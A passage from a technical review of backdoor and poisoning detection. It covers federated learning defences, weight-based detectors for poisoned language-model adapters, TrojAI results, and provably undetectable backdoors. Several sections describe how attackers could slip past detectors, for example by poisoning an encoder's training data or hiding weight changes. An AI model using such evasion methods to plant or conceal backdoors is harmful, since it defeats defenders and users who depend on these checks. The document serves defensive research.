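With FLGuard, the accuracy never falls by more than 2.9 points. Either FLGuard catches most of these updates or the ones it misses are too weak to do much damage, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The comparison with other defences is less reliable, because 11 of the 12 accuracies printed for them under this attack on evenly divided MNIST reappear unchanged for unevenly divided MNIST. One set is probably a copying error.

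The attack is also fairly limited because it adjusts only the size of the change. An attacker who has the encoders could also search for a direction that barely affects the encoders' output, and could vary the uploads. Testing FLGuard against such an attacker would be more informative about its security.

### Attacks already in the training data

FLGuard needs no labelled attacks, but this does not show that it can deal with any new one, because its encoders are retrained on updates that can include the attack they are supposed to detect. If 12 of 60 participants attack in every round, 60 of the 300 updates used for retraining are poisoned.

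An attack is therefore absent from the encoders' training data for at most five rounds after it begins. Lee and colleagues report accuracy after 300 to 2,000 rounds, depending on the dataset, and a gap of five rounds would hardly affect that accuracy. To test an unseen attack, they would have to introduce it just after retraining the encoders and count the detection errors over the next five rounds.

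Attackers could also try to influence the encoders through this training data. The variance filter keeps the entries on which participants differ most, so malicious participants could exaggerate differences in harmless entries to make the filter drop the ones they want to alter. Their updates would then stand out in the harmless entries, so this would work best a few rounds before the real attack. For this to succeed, the filter would have to reuse the entries it chose in those earlier rounds, and the random selection that feeds the second encoder would still be an obstacle.

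### GANcrop

At least one published detector, *GANcrop* (Gan, Gan and colleagues, 2024), applies the shared-labels scheme to model parameters. It uses the scheme to train an encoder that detects backdoors in federated learning.

The server gets its labels from a simulation. It takes a public dataset, adds triggers near the edges of some images, and trains one group of simulated participants on the poisoned images and another on the rest. It trains the encoder on the resulting parameters and then fits a classifier to the encodings. The simulated participants start each round from a common model, which removes one source of irrelevant differences. However, because the algorithm as written divides the images between the two groups, the encoder might learn to recognise how much data a participant had, unless the designer makes the two parts equal in size.

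The printed loss has a problem as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(d(u,v)^-/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(d(u,v_k)^+/\tau\big)}$$

Gan and colleagues define $d(u,v)^-$ as the distance between the members of a positive pair and $d(u,v_k)^+$ as the distance for a negative pair. If $d$ were a distance, minimising this loss would push positives apart and pull negatives together. According to their diagram, the similarity of positives should be as large as possible, so $d$ presumably stands for similarity.

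GANcrop repairs the models it flags instead of discarding them. It trains a generator to find a change to images that makes a flagged model misclassify them. This change should resemble the trigger. GANcrop then adds it to correctly labelled images, retrains the flagged model on them, and averages the repaired model with the models it classified as benign.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 40 participants, 30% of them malicious, with one kind of backdoor attack. Gan and colleagues counted a round as defended if the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. GANcrop defended more rounds than plain averaging and three standard defences, but fewer than GANsweep, a method that repairs models without first sorting them. Its accuracy on ordinary images was higher than GANsweep's but lower than that of the other four. A round took 477 seconds with GANcrop and 258 with plain averaging.

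Gan and colleagues do not report how many poisoned models the encoder found. The closest evidence is that the backdoor worked more often in the group of models the encoder judged benign than in the repaired group. The encoder may have missed some poisoned models, or honest participants may have started from a global model that already contained the backdoor and unknowingly sent it back. Checking the labels of individual participants would show which explanation is true.

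### Contrastive trust scores

*Trust-Aware Client Scoring in Federated Learning via Contrastive Attention and Representation Clustering* (Sarkhosh, 2026) uses a contrastive loss for the same purpose but does not apply it to parameters. Each participant runs its own images through a shared feature extractor, summarises the results in one vector, and sends this vector to the server with its update. A second network on the server compares the vectors and gives each participant $i$ a trust score $T_i$ between 0 and 1.

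The loss compares these scores in pairs. If two participants' vectors have a cosine similarity above a threshold, which Sarkhosh also calls $\tau$, the loss includes the first of the following terms. Otherwise it includes the second, where $m$ is a margin:

$$(T_i - T_j)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max\big(0,\; m - (T_i - T_j)^2\big)^2$$

Similar participants should thus receive similar scores, and dissimilar participants different ones. The second term has much the same flaw as a false negative pair, because it separates the scores of dissimilar participants even if both are honest. Sarkhosh counteracts this by halving these terms for pairs in large clusters, in addition to rewarding trust in such clusters.

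In six attack scenarios on photographs and traffic signs, every malicious participant received a lower score than every benign one, for an AUROC of 1.00, but each scenario had only two or four malicious participants. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method missed one of the two attackers in each of the two milder label-flipping scenarios. In the harshest scenario on CIFAR-10, the global model reached 77.12% with the method, compared with 26.86% for plain averaging and 76.17% for Multi-Krum, so the method improved only slightly on a much simpler defence.

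Sarkhosh calls the method unsupervised because it runs without labels, but choosing the weights of the loss did require them. A language model proposed 25 combinations of weights, and Sarkhosh kept the one that best separated known malicious participants from benign ones. The choice matters a great deal, since one poor combination gave malicious participants an average score of 0.80 and benign ones 0.35. The thesis includes no run without the contrastive loss, so the contribution of that loss is unclear, as it is in FLGuard.

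The method also relies on participants to compute their vectors honestly. Sarkhosh assumes that attackers alter only their training data and otherwise follow the protocol. An attacker who controls the whole device could compute the vector from clean images and send it with a poisoned update. FLGuard does not have this weakness, because it examines the same updates that the server later averages.

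### How the comparison has aged

Lee and colleagues compare FLGuard only with defenses from 2021 or earlier and omit FLAME and FLDetector, both from 2022. The later studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Dou and colleagues do not include FLGuard in their comparisons, so they can only show how well competing defenses perform in other experiments.

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and division of the data. FLTrust and DnC, two of the methods that collapsed on FEMNIST, were among the best against direct edits to updates. Averaged over all settings, FLTrust reached 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, and DnC reached 83.3% and 69.8%. The benchmark does not include FEMNIST, so these results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues. They also can't confirm that FLGuard's rivals fail on FEMNIST, the dataset where its advantages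 are largest.

The results of competing defenses also change with the setting. On unevenly divided MNIST, DnC never fell below 79% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it averaged 66.1% in the benchmark with one local training step per round. The benchmark divides the data differently and includes other attacks, and either difference could also affect FLGuard.

Uneven data caused problems for nearly every defence that Zhang and colleagues tested. Against direct edits, only FLTrust averaged about 80% or more, and the next best methods reached about 66%. FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the participants' own, which a server may not have. FLGuard does not need such data, so a good result on this benchmark would be valuable. Running FLGuard on it would also test the contrastive approach against attacks that Lee and colleagues did not choose.

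Newer detectors are reported to a higher standard, but the reports are not yet reliable. Dou and colleagues propose SafeFL, which examines models' behaviour rather than their parameters. It uses the history of the global model to create artificial training examples, then measures the loss of each participant's model on them. One version clusters the losses, and on CIFAR-10 it classified all participants correctly with no attack and under three of the attacks. The other version flags every model whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them. With no attack, it should therefore be right about half the time, but the paper's table lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 94%. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the near-perfect scores in the same table need independent confirmation.

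The benchmark results are also a reason to test FLGuard separately on backdoors. DnC was among the best defences against direct edits on MNIST, but attacks through the training data, most of them backdoors, succeeded against it 53.2% of the time. The rate was 18.8% for FLTrust, 22.2% for FLAME and 76.7% for plain averaging. DnC and FLGuard both look for the main directions in which updates vary, and an attacker can plant a backdoor without creating such a direction.

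## Tests on attacks absent from training

FLGuard's server keeps retraining its encoders on recent updates, so an attack is new to them for at most five rounds. A detector that screens downloaded models, however, learns from a fixed collection of examples, and an attacker can choose a method that the collection lacks.

Most of the main detectors that researchers have tested on attacks absent from training are ordinary classifiers that take a model's weights as input, and none are contrastive. Their results are still relevant because a contrastive encoder would take the same input and would also have to detect attacks that differ from those it was trained on.

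### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call a test "unseen" in at least four situations, and some are much harder than others.

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Another adapter with the trigger "cf", trained from a different seed | Trigger, attack method, task, base model |
| The trigger | The rare word "mn" instead of "cf" | Attack method, task, base model |
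| The attack method | A Biblical writing style instead of an inserted word | Task, base model |
| The dataset or architecture | A backdoor in a model that rates films, when all training models sorted news | Possibly the attack |

The boundaries between kinds of unseen attack are not sharp. If the training attacks all used small patches, a faint pattern over a whole image could count as either a new trigger or a new method. Some tests also change several things at once, so a poor result can't be attributed to any one of them.

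### Early detectors trained on simulated attacks

A defender who cannot predict the next attack can train a detector on many simulated ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with MNTD, the detector introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained many benign and poisoned networks, varying the trigger at random across the poisoned ones, and then trained a second network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart. MNTD classifies a model from its outputs on a small set of specially chosen inputs, so it has to run the model. The random variation makes it harder for the meta-classifier to rely on any single trigger, but its training still includes no examples of attack methods that the simulation cannot produce.

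In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained about 4,000 networks and a meta-model that detects backdoors from a network's weights. The meta-model classified new networks with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were of a type seen in training, but it was less accurate on other types. Most later work shows the same pattern.

### Three detectors of poisoned adapters

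Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, compare three weight-based detectors on attacks held out of training. None of the three uses a contrastive loss. The adapters come from PADBench, a collection of 13,300 that Sun, Cong and colleagues built for their own detector, PEFTGuard (2025). PADBench supplies the changes to two of the four matrices in each attention layer, the query and value matrices. The main experiments use adapters for Llama-2-7B with four attacks on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic:

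- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence to the text.
- RIPPLE adds rare words.
- Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular grammatical structure.
- StyleBkd rewrites it in a particular style.

PEFTGuard computes the full change $\Delta W = BA$ for both adapted weight matrices in every layer and passes the result to a convolutional network. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the input is about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter.

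The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which Pitzalis and colleagues call WSD, is at the other extreme. The version Pitzalis and colleagues describe computes five statistics from a single layer and fits a logistic regression to them.

Z-PEFT, their own detector, lies between the two. Attention layers consist of parallel parts called heads, and each head $h$ corresponds to its own block of rows in $B$. Z-PEFT computes the singular values of

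$$\Delta W_h = B_h A$$

for each head, and does so for the query matrix, the value matrix and the sum of the two changes. It summarises each set of singular values in 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values themselves. The others include the norms, the entropy $H$ and kurtosis of the singular values, the share of their total that falls to the largest one, and two measures of how many directions the change really uses:

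$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad r_{\text{effective}} = \exp(H)$$

If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is $12/9 = 1.33$ and the effective rank is 3.46. If all four are equal, both measures are 4. Doubling every singular value changes neither measure, so neither depends on an adapter's overall size, which can vary with training length and learning rate. Pitzalis and colleagues examined the trained detector and found that such measures of shape accounted for most of its decisions, while norms mattered less.

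With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, three matrices per head and 16 numbers per matrix, an adapter becomes a vector of 49,152 numbers. A logistic regression then classifies it.

### From one attack to another

The first experiment trains each detector on one attack and tests it on all four. Each cell in the table below gives Z-PEFT's AUROC first and PEFTGuard's second.

| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLE | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
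|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.670 | 0.917 / 0.845 | 0.882 / 0.718 |
| RIPPLE | 0.903 / 0.851 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.828 | 0.894 / 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.892 | 0.601 / 0.722 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.965 | 0.872 / 0.662 | 0.996 / 0.986 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard both score at least 0.996 on new adapters when the attack was seen in training. On the twelve combinations with a new attack, Z-PEFT averages 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815. Z-PEFT scores higher on eight of the twelve, and three of the four where it scores lower involve the Syntactic attack.

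The choice of training attack matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Z-PEFT scores 0.872 on RIPPLE after training on StyleBkd but 0.601 after training on Syntactic. Transfer is also asymmetric, since a detector trained on RIPPLE scores 0.776 on Syntactic. This can happen with a linear classifier if one attack shifts two features and another shifts only one of them. A classifier trained on the first attack may rely mostly on the feature that the second attack leaves unchanged, and so miss the second attack, whereas one trained on the second attack relies on the shared feature and detects both.

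Pitzalis and colleagues argue that spectral summaries transfer better because they obscure attack-specific patterns found in the raw weights. That may be right, but Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard also use different classifiers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the features.

### Why WSD scored near chance

WSD averaged 0.479 over the same twelve combinations, although Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report 100% accuracy. It did little better on the attacks it was trained on, scoring 0.452 on RIPPLE, 0.413 on Syntactic and 0.640 on StyleBkd. Its score on RIPPLE stayed between 0.443 and 0.452 whichever of these three attacks it was trained on. The low average apparently reflects how little usable information the five features contained about these adapters, rather than a failure to transfer.

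The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The version with 100% accuracy keeps four attention matrices separate and has 20 features. The version in the comparison has only five features, and PADBench lacks two of the four matrices. The base models also differ. Perhaps most important, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe adapters applied at layer 21, the layer their detector reads. An adapter that changes many layers can carry its backdoor in layers the detector doesn't read.

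Their attacks were also quite uniform. In one analysis, they translated the main direction of an adapter's change into words and looked for variants of "HACK" among the top 20. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the first variant had an average rank of 4.75. With 1% poisoned, usually none appeared in the top 20. Singular values do not indicate which word an attacker chose, but a short, fixed output may concentrate the change more than a varied one. The perfect score therefore applies to new adapters built much like the training adapters.

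### Training on several attacks

A defender can also train one detector on three attacks and test it on the fourth. The second column below shows the average of Z-PEFT's three single-attack results for the same test attack.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT, one training attack | Z-PEFT, three | PEFTGuard, three | WSD, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE | 0.767 | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
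| Syntactic | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

Pitzalis and colleagues compare a detector trained on a mix of attacks with the best single-attack detector for each test and find almost no difference on average. But choosing the best single-attack detector requires knowing the attack. Training on a mix raises Z-PEFT's mean AUROC to 0.943, from an average of 0.872 for single-attack detectors. Some of this gain may come from a larger training set rather than from the variety of attacks.

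PEFTGuard's results here need more caution. Its training was limited to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, which could explain why its 0.802 on InsertSent is lower than all three of its single-attack results. PEFTGuard's format would also take too much memory for contrastive training on large models. One rank-256 adapter takes about 4 GiB, so a batch of 32 adapters with two views each would take 256 GiB. A contrastive encoder would have to work from the thin matrices or from summaries.

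The next experiment adds adapters trained on film reviews, question answering and instructions, using several adapter methods and ranks from 8 to 2,048. With the wider collection, results improve slightly for RIPPLE (0.941) and StyleBkd (0.998) but worsen for InsertSent (0.936) and Syntactic (0.878). The attacks may not be fully unseen, because the collection also includes adapters poisoned with them on other datasets, and it is unclear from the description whether training excluded those adapters.

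Z-PEFT's clearest drop in performance is on Alpaca, an attack on an instruction-following model. It scores 1.000 on new Alpaca adapters when the training set includes other Alpaca adapters, but 0.635 when it includes none. The score falls even though the training set still includes Hard, a related attack on the same dataset.

### New ranks, adapter methods and base models

Changing only the rank hurts detection much less. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained on the Hard attack and held out one rank at a time, AUROC stayed above 0.98 for ranks from 8 to 1,024 and was 0.960 for 2,048. For rank 256, AUROC was 0.9999 in this experiment but 0.887 when the training set also contained other attacks and tasks. The extra variety may have hurt performance, as it did when Horwitz and colleagues added models from other trees, though the two test sets may not be identical.

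The adapter method can matter more than the attack. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of at least 0.992 on held-out DoRA, LoRA+, LoRA and QLoRA adapters, but 0.263 on AdaLoRA, which redistributes rank between matrices during training. In about three out of four pairs of a benign and a poisoned AdaLoRA adapter, it ranked the benign one as more suspicious. Reversing the scores would give 0.737, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to do this. When the training set included such adapters, the AUROC was 1.000.

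None of these experiments holds out an entire dataset or transfers a detector between base models. Z-PEFT scored above 0.99 on five base models, but it was trained separately for each. Results from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that transfer between base models would be difficult. They averaged five spectral statistics over each of 2,104 adapters. Adapters for the same model family had an average cosine similarity of 0.322, against −0.154 for different families, and no single cluster contained the poisoned adapters of all three families. A contrastive encoder trained on a mixture of families would probably learn to distinguish the families before it learned to distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones.

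### Evidence from detection competitions

Detection in image classifiers can transfer very well to a new trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on pictures of clothing with two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. They trained their linear classifier on one trigger and tested it on the other, using different benign models for training and testing. With sorted weights, AUROC for the two architectures was 0.83 and 0.97 on the checkerboard, and 1.00 and 0.99 on the watermark. Without sorting, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. Everything except the trigger stayed much the same, including the dataset and the method of planting the backdoor.

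The same classifier failed in a harder test from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran public detection competitions. In round 13, the training and test models differed in their distributions as well as their triggers. All seven versions of the classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.81 or more in the five other rounds on the leaderboard. Because the distributions also changed, the new triggers may not fully explain the low scores.

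Another detector scored 0.75 in round 13 by feeding norms, ranks and singular values to a classifier, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The weights evidently held some usable information that the linear classifier missed. But the best detector in that round reached 0.93 by trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that activates the backdoor.

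The programme's evaluators also tested detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. The report does not say which detectors read weights. Only the tests on later rounds resemble a defender's position. In those tests, one team's round 2 detectors transferred a little to round 3 and poorly to round 4, and none of its round 3 detectors did well on round 4. Its round 4 detectors did well on round 2, but by then the team had already had access to models from the earlier rounds.

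The effect of sorting on the linear classifier also depended on how a model's training began. For networks trained from random weights, sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. For two architectures fine-tuned from a common model, it lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81. A defender who does not know a model's origin may therefore make the wrong choice about whether to sort.

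Learned features show some promise. Reese and colleagues describe a network that ignores the order of neurons and layers, partly so that it can handle new architectures. In a round on malware detection, it scored 0.80 using raw weights and 0.67 using histograms of weights and eigenvalues. However, it was not trained contrastively, and it was too demanding to run on raw weights from larger models.

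### Natural weaknesses in benign models

TrojAI also found that benign models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. An attacker who discovers such an association can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Natural weaknesses in benign models complicate the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of benign models had a natural weakness that left the same trace in the weights as a backdoor. A detector that identified this trace perfectly would score these models the same as poisoned ones. Its AUROC would still be $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, but it would flag 10% of benign models.

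With label-based pairs, a contrastive loss would pull benign models with natural weaknesses towards other benign models and away from poisoned ones. If such models were common, training would tend to make the encoder discard the features they share with backdoored models, which might be the features that help detect new attacks. Some defenders would rather have these models flagged, because a dangerous shortcut matters to them whether or not an attacker caused it. They would need training labels that mark vulnerability instead of tampering.

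### False alarms when poisoned models are rare

A detector with a very high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters in a repository are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the benign ones. It would flag 95 poisoned adapters and 999 benign ones, so about 9% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned.

If benign and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9975. The next table applies the same assumption to two of Z-PEFT's results, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

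| AUROC | Poisoned adapters caught | Share of flagged adapters that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9975 | 95 of 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.943 (three training attacks, average) | 46 of 100 | 4.4% |
| 0.829 (InsertSent to RIPPLE) | 16 of 100 | 1.6% |

If a detector catches 95% of poisoned adapters, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the adapters it flags to be poisoned. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,150 benign test adapters without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 benign test adapters for each base model, but that result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of 5.8%, which would produce about 5,800 false alarms in this repository.

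The accuracies reported for Z-PEFT measure how well its scores separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, not how accurate the detector would be in use, as Pitzalis and colleagues state. They set the threshold so that the number of flagged adapters equals the known number of poisoned ones in the test set. A defender has to choose the threshold without that number, and often without examples of the attack.

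A detector can also assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In one TrojAI round on malware, the detector based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97. Giving every model a 50% probability of being poisoned would have produced a better cross-entropy of 0.69.

Such detectors can still save work. In the repository example, a defender could run trigger inversion on the 1,094 flagged adapters instead of all 100,000 and still test 95 of the 100 poisoned ones.

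### The missing comparison

There does not seem to be a published experiment that tests the same features, models and held-out attacks with and without a contrastive loss. PADBench and Z-PEFT's features would be a practical starting point. At least three detectors would be needed:

1. a logistic regression on the features, as in Z-PEFT
2. an encoder trained with an ordinary classification loss
3. the same encoder trained with a supervised contrastive loss, followed by a logistic regression on its output

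Comparing only the first and third detectors would mix the effect of the loss with that of a larger network. Including the second detector separates the two effects. A version with positive pairs only among benign models would also show whether pulling different attacks together helps or harms detection.

The experimenter must choose the temperature, the network and the threshold without using the held-out attack. If StyleBkd is the test attack, the experimenter can tune these settings by holding out each of InsertSent, RIPPLE and Syntactic in turn, then train on all three. Each batch should match benign and poisoned adapters by dataset, rank and adapter method. All three detectors should receive the same adapters and a similar amount of tuning.

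The results should include the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate as well as AUROC, and the test sets should be large. With 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.025, so a gain of 0.02 from the contrastive loss could easily be chance. With 250 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.011. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much of any remaining difference comes from the encoder's random initialization.

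## When parameters do not reveal the poisoning

A better loss can help only if poisoning leaves a trace in the parameters. Every way of pairing models assumes that it does, that the features keep this trace, and that the views do not erase it.

If a poisoned model and its clean version have the same architecture but give different outputs for some input, their parameters must differ. But someone who downloads a model does not have the clean version to compare it with, so they can detect the poisoning from the parameters only if the change stands out from the ordinary differences between benign models.

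### Outlying weights for the target class

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found such a trace in the last layer of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights $W_i$ for each class, and the score of class $i$ is $W_i \cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of features from the layer below. A training step on one example changes the row by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

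Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y_i$ is 1 if the example has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the model gives class $i$. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled $i$, and the features are never negative because they come from a ReLU. An ordinary row therefore grows only on images of its own class. But the attacker takes images from every class, adds the trigger and labels them all with the target class. The target row grows on all of these images, so its average weight should be unusually high.

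To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest average} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest average} - \text{smallest}}$$

Suppose a model has eight classes. Seven have averages spaced evenly from −0.03 to 0.03, and the eighth has an average of 0.10. Then $Q = 0.07/0.13 = 0.54$, which exceeds 0.468, the threshold for an outlier at 90% confidence with eight classes.

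The test was applied to 174 poisoned and 502 benign models from TrojAI. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the poisoned models and flagged 3.8% of the benign ones. For triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image, the paper gives two different miss rates at a false alarm rate of 9%, 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table. The table seems more plausible, since the text also notes that more of these models had low values of $Q$. The paper's headline result of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms therefore applies only to polygon triggers.

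In a model that estimates people's ages, poisoning raised the average weight of the target class, as predicted. That average was unusually low in the clean version, so it was not an outlier even after the increase. A defender with both versions could have seen the change, but defenders don't have the clean one. Attackers can also optimise a poisoned model so that its parameters look inconspicuous.

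### Later tests on models of code

*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) looked for the same shift in 27 poisoned language models that classify code. Some detect security defects, and others decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or inserted lines that have no effect. The backdoors worked between 43% and 100% of the time, but none of the models had shifted weights for the target class.

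Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the effect over more weights, and that these triggers need only small changes. Reese and colleagues also note that the effects may be subtler in deep networks and spread across several layers. This may be true, but it does not explain another result from the study of code models. When Hussain and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier on top, backdoors triggered by renamed variables still had success rates above 60%. Any backdoor in these models had to be in the classifier's own weights, yet the plots still showed no major shift. (The success rate may overstate the backdoor, because a weak classifier that calls most code safe could also score well without a trigger.)

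Changes to a row of weights can alter what a model does without changing the row's average. Suppose the row for one class has 768 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding 0.005 to half of them and subtracting 0.005 from the rest keeps the average the same and increases the standard deviation by about 3%. But if an input has features of 1 where the weights rose and 0 elsewhere, the class's score rises by 1.92, which multiplies its odds by almost seven.

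The original argument may also apply poorly to these models, because it requires features that are never negative, and the last layer of a transformer classifier often receives some that are. The statistic $Q$ doesn't work for two classes because its numerator and denominator are equal, so $Q$ is always 1. Hussain and colleagues compared smoothed plots of the weights instead. Their results show that this signature is missing, but the models could still contain a different trace.

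A companion study, *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024), compares one clean and one poisoned version of CodeBERT, a language model for code. The backdoor worked 99.2% of the time, but the two models' attention weights had almost identical distributions. Subtracting the pretrained weights showed that the poisoned model had changed slightly more than the clean one. With only one model of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

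A concentrated change is also hard to detect from the distribution of individual weights. Each attention matrix in CodeBERT has 768 rows and columns. If its entries were random with standard deviation $s$, its largest singular value would be about $55s$. Adding a change of that strength in a single direction would raise the standard deviation of the entries by only about 0.3%, but the largest singular value by about 25%. Real weight matrices are not random, so the exact figures would differ, but this may partly explain why spectral features of adapters worked so well on familiar attacks.

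### Distance between updates and difference in function

In federated learning, many defences treat an update as suspicious if it is far from the others. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FedMID*, argue that this distance is a poor indicator of whether two models behave differently. One reason is permutation symmetry, which allows two networks with different parameters to compute the same function.

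Han and colleagues tested the argument on five participants with the same starting weights, the same CIFAR-10 images and the same architecture, ResNet-18. Only the order of the training images differed. The participants' parameters moved further apart with each epoch. To compare the models' behaviour, they gave each model the same test images and measured how far apart its internal layers placed them. These patterns of distances changed little between models during training, and sometimes became more alike.

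In a second experiment, two of ten participants trained on flipped labels. Han and colleagues divided the average distance between benign participants by the average distance between benign and malicious ones. A ratio near 1 means that malicious participants are about as far from benign ones as benign ones are from each other. The ratio was much higher for parameters than for internal outputs, and for parameters it tended to rise during training.

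This is good evidence against using raw distance, but a learned encoder can do more than measure distance. Suppose each benign update contains random variation of length 3, spread evenly over 1,000 parameters, and a poisoned update also contains a shift of length 0.5. Two benign updates are then about $\sqrt{18} = 4.24$ apart, while a benign and a poisoned one are about $\sqrt{18.25} = 4.27$ apart, a ratio of 0.99, so distance is almost useless for telling them apart. But along the direction of the shift, the random variation has a standard deviation of only $3/\sqrt{1000} = 0.095$, so the shift is more than five standard deviations long.

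An encoder that finds this direction could separate the updates easily. Training on labelled examples can teach it to do so. Without labels, the direction has to stand out from the others in some way, for example because many attackers share the shift.

### Differences smaller than the noise

The views can erase a trace even if the features keep it. FLGuard's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and falls on about 307 of an update's 3,072 scaled values. The typical length of this displacement is

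$$0.1 \times \sqrt{307} \approx 1.75$$

If both views of an update receive separate noise, they are about 2.5 apart. Suppose an attack changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.03. The change has length $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66$, so the poisoned update is closer to the clean one than a typical noisy copy is. An encoder trained to ignore the noise might therefore ignore the attack too.

Comparing lengths overstates this risk, however, because the noise points in a different random direction each time. Along the fixed direction of this attack, the noise has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.032$, and the attack is more than 50 times as large. An encoder could therefore ignore most of the noise and still record the attack. Experiments would be needed to show whether FLGuard's encoder does so after about 50 training steps.

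To answer it, an experimenter could make a matched pair of updates, one clean and one poisoned, for the same participant. With $f$ as the encoder, the useful quantity is

$$R = \frac{\lVert f(x_{\text{poisoned}}) - f(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert f(x_{\text{noisy}}) - f(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{noisy}}$ is the clean update with FLGuard's noise added. In the example, $R$ is about 0.95 for an encoder that preserves distances. If training lowers $R$, the encoder is suppressing the attack more strongly than the noise. If $R$ rises, the attack is surviving better than the noise. The experimenter should also measure the distances between benign participants in the encoder's output, because a poisoned update can be easy to tell from its clean twin and still lie well within the benign group.

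The result depends on the attack. Lee and colleagues divide the values by the largest absolute value, so one extreme update can shrink the others. If its values were 20 times as large as the other participants', theirs would all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and many differences between them would be smaller than the noise in a single entry.

### Provably undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient algorithm. In their setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible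 advantage over guessing.

The paper gives three constructions:

| Construction | Networks | What the defender can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Query the model | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines | Read all weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLUs | Read all weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

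A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some modern encryption relies on their difficulty. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist and that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

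The first construction is not a threat to parameter inspection as such, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the added signature check from someone who reads the network. The other two are. In the cosine network, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where honest training draws the hidden weights $g_i$ at random and then fits only the output weights $w_i$. The malicious company follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the hidden weights from a different distribution that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest one.

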